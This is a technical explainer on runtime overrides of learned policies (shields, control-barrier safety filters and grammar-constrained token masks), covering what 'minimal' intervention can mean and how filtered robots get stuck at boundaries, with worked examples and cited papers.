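# Side effects of minimally overriding a learned policy to enforce constraints

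## What it means to override a learned policy at runtime

A runtime override is a separate component that checks each of a learned policy's choices before it takes effect and replaces any that would break a rule. The replacement is a permitted choice, often the nearest one the component can find. The policy might be a neural network steering a drone or a language model writing database queries. Engineers add the override because training alone doesn't prove that the policy will stay within the limits they care about. Robotics and text generation use different terms for overrides, but the structure is much the same.

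### States, actions and policies

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step the program receives a *state*, a description of its situation, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and returns a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. The usual aim, as Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, set it out, is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

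$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the example of a delivery drone on a city grid. The state is the drone's cell, the actions are moves north, east, south and west, and wind sometimes pushes the drone off course. Designers can subtract reward for collisions, but this only discourages collisions without ruling them out. In one of the overview's simulations, a drone trained only with rewards settled on the shortest and narrowest route, where it had a relatively high risk of hitting a building.

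A language model fits the same scheme. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its policy is the probability it assigns to each token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, as in *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026). The current state and action fully determine the next state, which is the old text plus the new token.

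### The override as a function

Call the policy as it would act alone the *base policy*, its choice the *proposed action*, and whatever the system finally carries out the *executed action*. An override is then a function $\phi$ of the state and the proposed action:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \phi(s, a_{\text{proposed}}), \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \text{ whenever } a \text{ is safe in } s$$

The second half makes it an override rather than a second controller. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, split the mechanism into a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe on its own, and an intervention scheme that decides what to execute when the monitor rejects the proposal. Two measures describe how much an override intervenes. The *intervention rate* is the share of steps on which it changes the proposed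 action, and the *correction size* is the distance between the proposed and executed actions.

An action counts as safe only if it leaves some way to keep following the rule indefinitely, or at least for as long as the task lasts. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge, even though it hasn't broken any rule yet. Working out which actions are safe in this sense takes the most computation, and engineers usually do most of it in advance.

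### One step of a shield

A shield handles discrete choices. Engineers compute it from a formal rule and a simplified model of the world. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate it with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water leaves at up to 1 litre per second and enters at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The learner is trained to find an energy-saving schedule within those limits.

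The shield is computed by solving a game between the controller and an environment that may pick the worst inflow and outflow the model allows. The algorithm starts from the forbidden states and works backwards, adding every state from which the environment can force a violation whatever the controller does, until there are no more to add. The remaining states form the *winning region*, and the shield permits exactly those actions that are sure to keep the system inside it. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

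Suppose the tank holds 95 litres, the valve is shut, and the policy proposes opening it. Three seconds of full inflow could add six litres, so the shield keeps the valve shut. It blocks opening at any level above 93 litres. At 60 litres, the shield would let the policy open the valve, provided the valve had been shut for long enough.

This correction after the policy has chosen is called *post-shielding*. In *pre-shielding*, the shield first lists the safe actions and the policy picks among them; at 95 litres the list has one entry. Post-shielding is easier to add because it only overwrites the unsafe action, whereas pre-shielding needs a policy or learning algorithm that accepts a list of exclusions. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the policy ranks several actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. If none of the ranked actions is safe, the shield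 substitutes an arbitrary safe action, so their term "minimal interference" refers to how rarely the shield acts, not to how closely the substitute resembles the policy's proposal.

### One step of action projection

A robot's motor commands are continuous quantities, so there is no list to go through, but there is usually a sensible notion of distance. Action projection executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a small optimisation problem that the system solves afresh at every step:

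$$a_{\text{executed}} = \arg\min_{\hat a} \ \text{dist}(a_{\text{proposed}}, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to } \hat a \text{ being verified safe in } s$$

Something still has to supply the safety test. One option is to search at each step for a backup trajectory that ends in a known safe region. Another, very common in safety filters for robots, is a *control barrier function*. This is a function $h$ of the state $x$ that measures the remaining safety margin: positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary, negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require every command $u$ to satisfy

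$$\dot h(x,u) \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x))$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. In words, the margin may shrink only at a limited rate. That limit tightens as the margin gets smaller, and on the boundary the margin may not shrink at all.

In the 1940s Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a set exactly when its motion at the boundary never points outward. According to Ames and colleagues, later researchers extended this test to the interior, at first by requiring that the margin never shrink. That rule is safe but far too strict, because it would stop a robot from approaching a wall. The term $-\alpha(h)$ relaxes the rule by allowing the margin to shrink inside the set.

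Suppose a robot is rolling towards a wall, $h$ is its distance from the wall in metres, the command is its speed in metres per second, and $\alpha(h)=h$. The condition is then that the speed must not exceed the distance. At 3 metres, a proposed speed of 2 metres per second passes unchanged. At 1 metre, the same proposal fails, and the nearest permitted command is 1 metre per second, so the correction size is 1. At the wall, the robot may stand still or back away.

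Real robots have more dimensions, but the calculation stays fast for a large class of machines whose equations of motion are linear in the command. The projection is then a quadratic program, a standard type of problem solvable in real time. For commands with no upper limit, Wang and colleagues give a closed-form solution. The filter leaves a compliant proposal unchanged and otherwise pushes it in the direction that raises the margin fastest, stopping as soon as the inequality holds. They contrast this with a *switching* filter, which does nothing until the state reaches the boundary and then hands control to the fallback policy, a design that can make the commands chatter.

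### One step of a token mask

Constrained decoding applies the idea to text. The rule is typically a formal grammar, such as the syntax of a programming language or of JSON, a common data format. At each step a parser, a program that tracks the text's position in the grammar, determines which tokens may come next. This test looks ahead, as a shield's does. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) treats an ordinary token as admissible exactly when some continuation would still complete a valid output, and the stop token as admissible only when the text is already complete.

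The decoder then applies the *token mask*. A language model produces a raw score for every token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The mask sets the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity first, so their probability becomes zero and the rest rescale to sum to one. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $p$ the base policy's probabilities, Alpay and Senturk's formula amounts to

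$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{w \in A} p(w)} \ \text{ for } v \in A, \qquad q(v) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

For example, a form field might have to contain `true` or `false`. The model gives 0.3 to `true`, 0.1 to `false`, and 0.6 to tokens that would begin a different answer, such as "pending". Masking those tokens raises `true` to 0.75 and `false` to 0.25. The 0.6 is the *discarded probability*, which does not appear in the finished text.

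Krasowski and colleagues give the same formula for masking a robot's discrete actions, so a token mask is in effect a pre-shield over a vocabulary. Checking every token in a large vocabulary at every step would be slow. *XGrammar-2* (2026) explains that its predecessor, XGrammar, avoids this by doing most of the checks in advance and storing the results. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that engines of this kind are now built into SGLang and vLLM, two widely used frameworks for running language models.

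### What the guarantee is relative to

All three families come with sound proofs. A token mask allows a token only if the text can still be completed validly, and it allows the stop token only once the text is valid, so any output that reaches the stop token is valid. What these proofs guarantee depends on the constraints and assumptions the engineers supply.

Overriding a learned policy at runtime means imposing a written rule on its output. In *Decode-Time Grammars*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a small language model write database queries under a grammar that accepted any well-formed name as a column. On a test set chosen for difficulty, all 90 queries named a column that did not exist. The mask enforcing the grammar had worked perfectly, but the grammar was too loose. Rebuilding it during generation to admit only names that existed made such errors impossible. The researchers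 point out that even then, the guarantee covers only what the decoder can emit, not whether the program does what the user wanted or whether generation ever finishes.

Shields and safety filters also need a conservative model of the world. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to cover every safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, even though this sometimes means rejecting safe actions. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues guarantees nothing once the environment does something its model excludes. Their game counts that case as a win for the controller, because no strategy could plan for it. Barrier functions degrade more gracefully. Ames and colleagues prove that their condition also draws the system back towards the safe set if noise or modelling error has pushed it out.

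A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly, according to the *Communications of the ACM* overview. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical AI* that a stale estimate of the robot's position can mislead both the policy and its safeguard, and that proofs in continuous time do not automatically carry over to a controller that samples the world at intervals. A token mask does not have to estimate its state, because that state is the text itself, which the decoder reads exactly.

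Some shields guarantee only a low probability of harm, and that guarantee must be worded carefully. The overview describes a toy problem in which the chance of disaster must stay below 10% over four steps, and any policy that takes a certain risky action at most once complies. A shield that permits the action whenever a safe enough future remains possible will permit it at every step, so a policy can take it every time and break the limit even though the shield is working as designed.

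### Why engineers favour the design

The main advantage of overriding a policy at runtime is that nobody has to inspect or modify the policy itself. The shield in Alshiekh and colleagues' construction depends only on the rule, the model of the world and the actions it observes. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes runtime filters in general as securing learned controllers without constraining how they were trained. An engineer can therefore add or change a rule after training. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) makes the same case for text, where the user writes a new grammar for each task and leaves the model's weights unchanged. However, the decoder needs access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold.

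An override can certify individual actions, within the limits above, whereas a penalty in the reward or a cap on expected harm during training only makes violations rarer on average. An override can also speed up learning. In Alshiekh and colleagues' simulated driving task, the shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing when training ended.

### Three suspected side effects

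The *Communications of the ACM* overview calls shields permissive because a policy that proposes only safe actions behaves as if no shield were there. One concern is how the system behaves when the shield does intervene. A corrected action is one the base policy did not choose, and a series of small corrections might leave a robot stuck or jittering, or push a language model into text it would hardly ever write on its own.

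An observer who watches only executed actions sees a compliant system whether the base policy proposes one violation a year or one a second. Gao and colleagues ask evaluators to attribute violations separately to the policy and to its safeguards, which requires a record of the actions the policy proposed.

Overriding a policy can also affect its further training. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that if a learner's unsafe proposals earn the reward of their safe replacements, it never has to learn to avoid them, so the shield must stay on after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) identifies a related difficulty, *action aliasing*, in which projection maps many different unsafe proposals to the same safe action, so their returns are identical. Others see exposure to the override as a benefit. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robot policies train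 and run with the same filter and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

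## What counts as a minimal override

Nearly all designers of overrides promise to change the policy's behaviour "as little as possible", but the phrase can mean at least four things. An override may intervene only when necessary, make the smallest change to the action, stay as close as possible to the policy's probability distribution, or make the smallest change over a whole run or text. Pandya and Wakankar (2019), in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, call the choice among such meanings a central issue in designing shields. An override that is minimal in one sense can be drastic in another, so a claim that a mechanism barely interferes means little unless its designers say which sense they mean.

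### Intervening only when necessary

Software security has a careful account of this idea. There, a monitor sits between an untrusted program and the machine, and edits the program's stream of actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, modelled such monitors as state machines that can pass an action on, suppress it, insert others or halt the program. They set two requirements. *Soundness* means that every run coming out of the monitor obeys the rule. *Transparency* means that a run which already obeyed the rule keeps its meaning. If $E$ is the monitor, $\sigma$ the proposed run and $P$ the set of runs that obey the rule, then

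$$E(\sigma) \in P \ \text{ for every } \sigma, \qquad E(\sigma) \cong \sigma \ \text{ whenever } \sigma \in P$$

The symbol $\cong$ stands for an equivalence that depends on the system. In some systems, for instance, closing a file twice has the same effect as closing it once. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that ignores the program and outputs nothing is sound for any rule that permits an empty run. For programs that need an answer before they can continue, Ligatti and colleagues define a stricter version, *precise enforcement*, in which the monitor must release each action of a good run, unaltered, before it processes the next. Robot controllers need the strict version because a steering command is no use if it arrives late.

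Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, give the counterpart for control. They start from a set of failure states that the system must never enter. A set of states is *controlled-invariant* if some policy can keep the system inside it forever, and $\Omega^*$ is the largest such set that contains no failure state. It plays the same part as a shield's winning region. An action is safe in state $s$ if every state that could follow it lies in $\Omega^*$. Writing $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for the set of safe actions, a *perfect* or *least-restrictive* filter is any function $\phi$ such that, for every $s$ in $\Omega^*$,

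$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

A perfect filter applies soundness and transparency to each action, replacing every unsafe action with a safe one and leaving every safe action unchanged. The definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one. In a state with $m$ unsafe and $n$ safe actions, there are $n^m$ ways to choose the replacements, so three unsafe and two safe actions give eight perfect filters. One might always pick the gentlest option and another the most violent, and both are equally "least restrictive". Oh and colleagues' theorem that training under a perfect filter need not reduce long-run reward holds for all eight.

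An override also counts as "necessary" if the action has any chance of leaving $\Omega^*$, because the filter must guarantee safety. A perfect filter therefore always overrides an action with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving $\Omega^*$, even though nearly all of those runs would have ended well. A filter built on an invariant set smaller than $\Omega^*$ is still sound, but it is no longer least-restrictive.

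Barrier functions show how much this sense of minimality can differ from the others. In the earlier example of a robot rolling towards a wall, the barrier condition slows the robot when it is still a metre away, even though it can stop instantly and is not yet in danger. A perfect filter would allow every speed until the robot reached the wall and then command a dead stop. The barrier filter acts earlier and more often, but it slows the robot gradually.

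*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) calls a text decoder *minimally invasive* if every valid output that the unconstrained model can generate for a given prompt remains possible under the constraint. This is a form of transparency. A naive decoder that accepts only one grammar symbol at a time can violate it. For example, a model writing JSON may assign the highest probability to a single token that contains both a closing quotation mark and the colon after it. The naive decoder rejects that valid token and forces the model to produce the same characters as separate tokens, a sequence it would otherwise rarely generate. A mask that allows every token with some valid completion avoids this problem. However, the definition covers only which outputs are possible, so a decoder could satisfy it while making a valid sentence a thousand times less likely.

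### What soundness and transparency leave open

Soundness and transparency don't restrict how a monitor repairs a bad run, as long as the result is good. Suppose one doctor forgets to file a form in a hospital's drug-dispensing system, and the monitor responds by refusing every later request from every doctor. No hospital would want this monitor, but it would be sound, provided an empty pharmacy log broke no rule, and transparent, because it would never change a run in which everyone filed their forms.

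Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, showed that the edit automata people write by hand, including Ligatti and colleagues' own running example, differ from the ones constructed in the theorems about edit automata. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, discusses a related complaint from Bielova and colleagues that most approaches treat the rule and the monitor as the same object, so whoever writes the rule must also work out how to enforce it. Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, in *A Modular Runtime Enforcement Model using Multi-Traces*, note that a monitor may have several valid replacements to choose from and that the literature offered no way to pick the best. Their model separates stating the rule from enforcing it, so that a monitor can compare the possible repairs and select one.

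Bielova and Massacci's own answer, in *Predictability of Enforcement*, was a third requirement. As *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) explains, they introduced *predictability* because soundness and transparency do not fix the extent to which a monitor should modify invalid behaviour. The idea resembles continuity in calculus, where a small change in the input produces only a small change in the output. One simple way to write such a requirement uses a distance $d$ between runs and two tolerances, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$:

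$$d(\sigma,\tau) \le \delta \ \Rightarrow\ d(E(\sigma),\tau) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every good run } \tau$$

If a run is close to a good run, the monitor's output must also be close to that good run. With both tolerances at zero, this condition requires only that good runs stay unchanged, which is the strictest form of transparency. The hospital monitor violates the condition for any reasonable tolerances, because the faulty run differed from a good one by one form and the monitor's output was missing hundreds of prescriptions.

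*Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement* instead checks whether a monitor is the least intrusive of all the adequate monitors for the same rule. Both approaches require a way to measure the size of a change, and the remaining senses of "minimal" differ in which measure they use.

### Making the smallest change to the action

In action projection, which safe command is "nearest" depends on how much a change in each part of the command counts. Engineers express this with a weighting matrix $G$. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, write the filter as a search for the smallest correction $v$ to add to the proposed command:

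$$v = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \theta^{\top} G\,\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \eta + b^{\top}\theta \ge 0$$

Here $\eta$ is the amount by which the proposal satisfies the barrier condition, and is negative if the proposal breaks it. The vector $b$ records how strongly each component of the command affects the safety margin. The solution is $v = 0$ when $\eta \ge 0$, and otherwise

$$v = \frac{-\eta\; G^{-1} b}{b^{\top} G^{-1} b}$$

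The correction therefore points along $G^{-1}b$, so its direction depends on the engineer's choice of $G$. It points along $b$ only when the weights are equal.

Suppose a drone's command is a forward speed $u_1$ and a sideways speed $u_2$, and near a slanted wall the rule requires $u_1 + u_2 \le 2$, which gives $b = (-1,-1)$. The policy proposes $(3, 1)$, which exceeds the limit by 2, so $\eta = -2$.

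| Weight on forward speed | Weight on sideways speed | Correction | Executed command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (−1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| 1 | 3 | (−1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | 1 | (−0.5, −1.5) | (2.5, −0.5) |

All three commands are the "smallest change", but the drone keeps drifting to the same side in one, flies straight ahead in another, and drifts the opposite way in the third. Without explicit weights, the result still depends on the units. If the software records sideways speed in centimetres per second and forward speed in metres per second, an unweighted projection counts a sideways change 10,000 times as heavily as a forward change of the same size. The executed command is then almost exactly $(1, 1)$. For a robot arm whose commands mix angles with lengths, no choice of units is neutral.

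A small change to the command may also be a poor driving decision. Suppose a car is heading for a parked van, and its policy proposes steering 4 degrees to the left without braking. The only safe options are to steer at least 5 degrees to the left or to brake at 6 metres per second squared or more. Projection with equal weights picks 5 degrees, because that changes the command by 1 while braking would change it by 6, and the car barely clears the van. A careful driver would probably brake. Because the distances are squared, projection picks braking only if the engineers weight steering more than 36 times as heavily as braking.

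The near miss happens because the closest point in a set to a point outside it always lies on the set's edge, so projection always replaces a forbidden command with one that only just passes the test. How dangerous that is depends on what the test requires. If engineers want clearance, they have to build it into the rule, for example by treating the van as half a metre wider than it is, because the distance function measures only how much the command changes, not how close the vehicle comes to the van.

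Discrete actions may have no natural distance between them. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road, and the two roads must never have green at once. If the controller proposes green for both, and no emergency vehicle is coming, a shield has three valid repairs: green for the highway only, green for the farm road only, or red for both. Pandya and Wakankar measure such changes by Hamming distance, the number of individual signals that differ. Red for both is then the largest change, although a traffic engineer might consider it the most cautious, and the other two repairs tie. Their software settles ties with a preference order that the user supplies. This is sensible, but it means that the user's preference, rather than minimality, decides which road gets the green light.

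### Staying closest to the policy's distribution

Language models usually draw each token at random, as many learned controllers do with actions. An override can then try to preserve the probabilities instead of any single choice. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution $q$ from the policy's distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

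The divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Let $p$ be the policy's distribution, $C$ the set of outcomes that obey the constraint, and $p(C)$ their total probability under $p$, which must be above zero. The *conditional distribution* $p_C$ is the closest to $p$ among all distributions that put their whole probability on $C$. It sets $p_C(x) = p(x)/p(C)$ inside $C$ and zero outside.

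The proof takes two steps. Inside $C$, $p(x)$ equals $p(C)\,p_C(x)$, and substituting this into the definition gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{x \in C} q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(C)\,p_C(x)} = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_C) - \log p(C)$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, so only $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_C)$ is left to minimise. It cannot be negative. Since $\log t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$, summing over the outcomes that $q$ uses gives

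$$-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_C) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{p_C(x)}{q(x)} \le \sum_x \bigl(p_C(x) - q(x)\bigr) \le 0$$

with equality only when $q = p_C$. (A $q$ that uses an outcome to which $p$ gives zero probability has infinite divergence and is out of the running.) The smallest possible cost is therefore $-\log p(C)$, and conditioning is the only way to achieve it.

The token mask does this for a single token. In the earlier form-field example, where masking raised `true` from 0.3 to 0.75 and `false` from 0.1 to 0.25, the KL divergence from the original distribution is $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$. A filter that leaves valid answers alone and turns everything else into `false` gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, with a divergence of about 1.36. If the mask works by redrawing until a valid token comes up, both methods override only invalid proposals, so they do equally well on the test of intervening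 only when necessary, but the mask stays closer to the original distribution in KL divergence.

This result also depends on how distance is measured. Another standard measure is *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. By that measure both overrides are 0.6 from the original, as is any other override that keeps valid proposals and replaces invalid ones with valid ones. The distance is always $1 - p(C)$, the discarded probability, which is the smallest possible for a compliant distribution. Only conditioning minimises KL divergence, because KL divergence also penalises changes in the relative odds of the valid answers.

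None of these measures accounts for meaning. Suppose a bridge inspector's software bans the word "unsafe" from reports. After "The bridge is", a model assigns probability 0.90 to "unsafe", 0.06 to "closed" and 0.04 to "safe". Masking "unsafe" raises "closed" to 0.6 and "safe" to 0.4. This is the closest compliant distribution, but it calls the bridge safe 40% of the time, when the original model would have called it unsafe 90% of the time. Counting changed words has the same problem. "The bridge is safe" differs from "The bridge is unsafe" by only one word but means the opposite, while "The bridge needs urgent repairs" differs by more words and keeps the meaning.

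The size of the override here is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$, well above the 0.92 of the form field, and a decoder could record it as a warning. But it would be the same size if the remaining words were "dangerous" and "hazardous", which would do no harm. Ligatti and colleagues' equivalence relation lets an engineer declare that two different runs mean the same thing, but their definition uses it only to protect runs that were already good. Repairing a bad sentence faithfully would require measuring how much two meanings differ.

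### Making the smallest change over a whole run

An override can also aim to minimise the total change from start to finish. With a distance $D$ between runs, the ideal repair of a proposed run $\sigma$ is

$$\arg\min_{\tau \in P}\ D(\tau, \sigma)$$

Bloem and colleagues require the deviation $D$ between two runs to be zero when the runs are identical, to stay the same when a further step agrees, and to grow when a further step differs. Their *optimal* shield never deviates by more than the severity of the violation. One measure of severity is the distance from the proposed run to the nearest permitted run. They prove that such a shield cannot change anything until a violation is unavoidable.

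The two demands can conflict. Consider a rule that a document must use either British or American spelling throughout, and a draft that contains "color" once and then ten British spellings. An editor who can see the whole draft changes one word. An override that works word by word leaves "color" alone, because it breaks no rule when it appears, and must then change all ten British spellings. The number of extra changes grows without limit as the document gets longer. Under this measure of severity, no optimal shield exists for such a rule, because deciding which spelling to correct requires knowing what comes later. *Regular Repair of Specifications* (Riveros, Benedikt and Puppis, 2011) therefore treats repair of a complete string and repair of a stream as separate problems, and analyses the streaming case as a game.

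Shield designers have used approximations of minimal override. Bloem and colleagues' *k-stabilizing* shield may deviate for at most $k$ consecutive steps after a violation becomes unavoidable. If a second violation occurs during that recovery period, the shield keeps enforcing the rule but no longer limits its deviations. Deviations within the period are not penalized, whatever their size.

In the traffic light example, suppose a further rule requires an interval of red for both roads before green can pass from one to the other. The farm road has green, and the controller wrongly proposes green for both roads. The shield can correct this by changing one signal, turning the highway's light back to red. But if the controller next proposes green for the highway alone, the shield has to intervene again, because there has been no interval of red for both. If the shield had answered the first error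 with red for both, it could have let the next proposal pass. Either way it changes two signals, over two steps in the first case and in one step in the second. If the controller had instead proposed green for the farm road alone next, the one-signal repair would have changed fewer signals in total. The shield that Bloem and colleagues' software built for these rules may deviate only at the moment of the error, so it has to answer with red for both, the larger change at that step.

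*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) describes minimum deviation as deliberately flexible and calls for shields that deviate as infrequently as possible, which favours counting the steps at which a shield deviates over counting the signals it changes. Pandya and Wakankar instead minimise the expected number of signals changed over the next $H$ steps. They treat every input as equally likely, an assumption they call simplistic. With $H = 0$, their method reduces to an earlier design that makes the smallest change at each step without looking ahead. In their experiments, larger values of $H$ made deviations rarer in the long run. They also measure the longest stretch over which a shield keeps altering outputs that already comply with the rule. This happens because the shield's output history differs from the controller's after a repair, and a step that is legal after one history may be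 illegal after the other.

In all these hardware examples, the shield's changes to the controller's output do not affect how the controller runs. With robots and language models, each correction changes the state from which the policy makes its next proposal. The run the policy would have produced alone then differs from the list of proposals it made under the override, and a small total distance from one does not imply a small distance from the other. For a language model, the KL result can avoid this problem because it applies to whole texts as well as single tokens. The closest compliant distribution is then the model's own distribution over complete texts, conditioned on the text being valid. A token mask generally produces a different distribution, because it rescales the probabilities at each step without accounting for how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending.

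## Stuck points and oscillation under safety filters

A safety filter solves a new optimisation problem at every instant, without accounting for where its corrections lead. Even if each correction is the smallest possible, the robot may stop short of its goal, shake against a boundary or drift away permanently. Control engineers have worked out when this happens, mostly for base policies simple enough to write as formulas. The central result also covers a neural network, provided its output has no sudden jumps and it would always bring the robot to its goal without a filter.

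### Where a filtered robot gets stuck

An *equilibrium* is a state the system never leaves once it is exactly there. It is *stable* if the system returns to it after a small nudge, and a *saddle* if nudges in some directions die away but nudges in others grow and carry the system away. Mestres and colleagues start from a base policy whose only equilibrium is the goal, which it reaches from every starting state. They work out which new equilibria a barrier-function filter creates.

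Let $\tilde f(x)$ be the velocity of the state under the base policy, $g(x)$ the matrix that turns commands into motion, $G$ the filter's weighting matrix, and $\nabla h$ the direction in which the safety margin $h$ grows fastest. A state $x_*$ other than the goal is an equilibrium of the filtered system exactly when

$$h(x_*) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde f(x_*) = \delta\, g\,G^{-1} g^{\top}\nabla h(x_*) \ \text{ for some } \delta < 0$$

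The first condition puts the stuck point on the safe boundary. The second requires the base policy's motion and the filter's push to cancel exactly. For a robot that commands its own velocity, under a filter with equal weights, the policy must be driving the robot into the boundary at a right angle. If the robot approached at a slant, the filter would remove only the part of the velocity directed into the boundary, and the robot would slide along it.

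### A disc between the robot and its goal

Suppose such a robot is heading for the origin, and a disc of radius 1 centred at $(3,0)$ is in the way. The base policy commands the velocity $(-a x_1, -b x_2)$, where $a$ and $b$ set how strongly it corrects each coordinate. At $(4,0)$, the point on the rim farthest from the goal, it commands $(-4a, 0)$, straight at the disc's centre. The filter blocks inward motion at the rim, and the command has no sideways component, so the robot stops.

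To see whether it stays there, move it round the rim by an angle $\theta$, to $(3+\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The filter cancels the part of the command that points towards the centre. The rest runs along the rim and changes the angle at the rate

$$\dot\theta = a(3+\cos\theta)\sin\theta - b\sin\theta\cos\theta = \sin\theta\,\bigl(3a + (a-b)\cos\theta\bigr)$$

For a small angle, $\sin\theta \approx \theta$ and $\cos\theta \approx 1$, which gives

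$$\dot\theta \approx (4a-b)\,\theta$$

With $a=b=1$ the rate is $3\theta$, so any small angle grows, and the robot moves around the disc and continues to the goal. With $a=1$ and $b=5$ the rate is $-\theta$, so the angle shrinks and the robot slides back to $(4,0)$.

The full formula also gives the extent of the trap. For $a=1$, $b=5$ it is zero again where $\cos\theta = 3/4$, about 41 degrees to either side of $(4,0)$. A robot that touches the rim between those two points ends up at $(4,0)$, while one that touches it further round escapes. Many paths lead into the trap because this policy corrects $x_2$ much faster than $x_1$, which brings the robot close to the horizontal axis before it reaches the disc. For example, a robot that starts at $(8,3)$, well clear of the disc, gets stuck.

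*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) gave an early proof that such traps exist even for a point robot and a round obstacle. It studied a slightly different design, in which a single quadratic program handles both safety and progress, where progress means lowering a *Lyapunov function* $V$, a measure of how far the system is from its goal. In this design, a stuck point is a trap if the contour line of $V$ bends more sharply there than the obstacle does.

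The same comparison explains what happens at the disc. The base policy always moves to reduce $V = a x_1^2 + b x_2^2$. With $a=1$, $V$ is 16 at $(4,0)$. A tenth of a radian round the rim, $V$ is 15.97 if $b=1$ but 16.01 if $b=5$. So if $b=5$, the robot would first have to move away from its goal, as measured by $V$, to get past the disc.

### What tuning can remove

Engineers usually tune a barrier filter by changing $\alpha$, the function that sets how fast the margin may shrink, but this does not move the stuck points. Mestres and colleagues prove that these points are the same for every valid choice of $h$ and $\alpha$.

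Changing the filter's weights can remove the trap. If the filter weights a change in the $x_1$ velocity $w$ times as heavily as a change in the $x_2$ velocity, the rate near $(4,0)$ becomes $(4aw-b)\theta$. With $a=1$, $b=5$ and $w=2$, the rate is $3\theta$ and the trap disappears. But the engineer has to know about the trap first, and the new weights alter every other correction the filter makes.

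Some stuck point will remain. Mestres and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that no controller of the kind they study can avoid a bounded obstacle and also reach the goal from every starting point. Some paths go left around the obstacle and others go right, so they must divide somewhere. If they divide at a saddle, the starting points that lead exactly to it have zero area, so a robot will almost never stop there for good, but it can still be delayed. In the disc example with $a=b=1$, an angle grows from 0.001 to 0.1 radians in about 1.5 seconds. With $b=3.9$, just short of the value that creates a trap, this takes about 45 seconds.

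For a system with two state variables, Mestres and colleagues also count the stuck points, assuming that each is either a saddle or stable:

- Around a single bounded obstacle the number is odd, with one more saddle than traps. The disc has one saddle when $b$ is below $4a$, and two saddles and a trap when it is above.
- Inside a bounded safe region the number is even, with as many traps as saddles.

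The second case shows that a robot can get stuck without an obstacle. In one of their examples, the safe region is a round room of radius $\sqrt{10}$ centred at $(0,2)$, and the goal is the origin. The base policy would reach the goal from anywhere, but on a curved route. At the point $(3,3)$ on the wall, it commands the velocity $(9,3)$, which points straight out of the room, so the filtered robot is trapped there. In another example, a U-shaped obstacle has a trap on its inner wall for every linear base policy that would reach the goal unfiltered, so changing the policy's gains cannot remove the trap.

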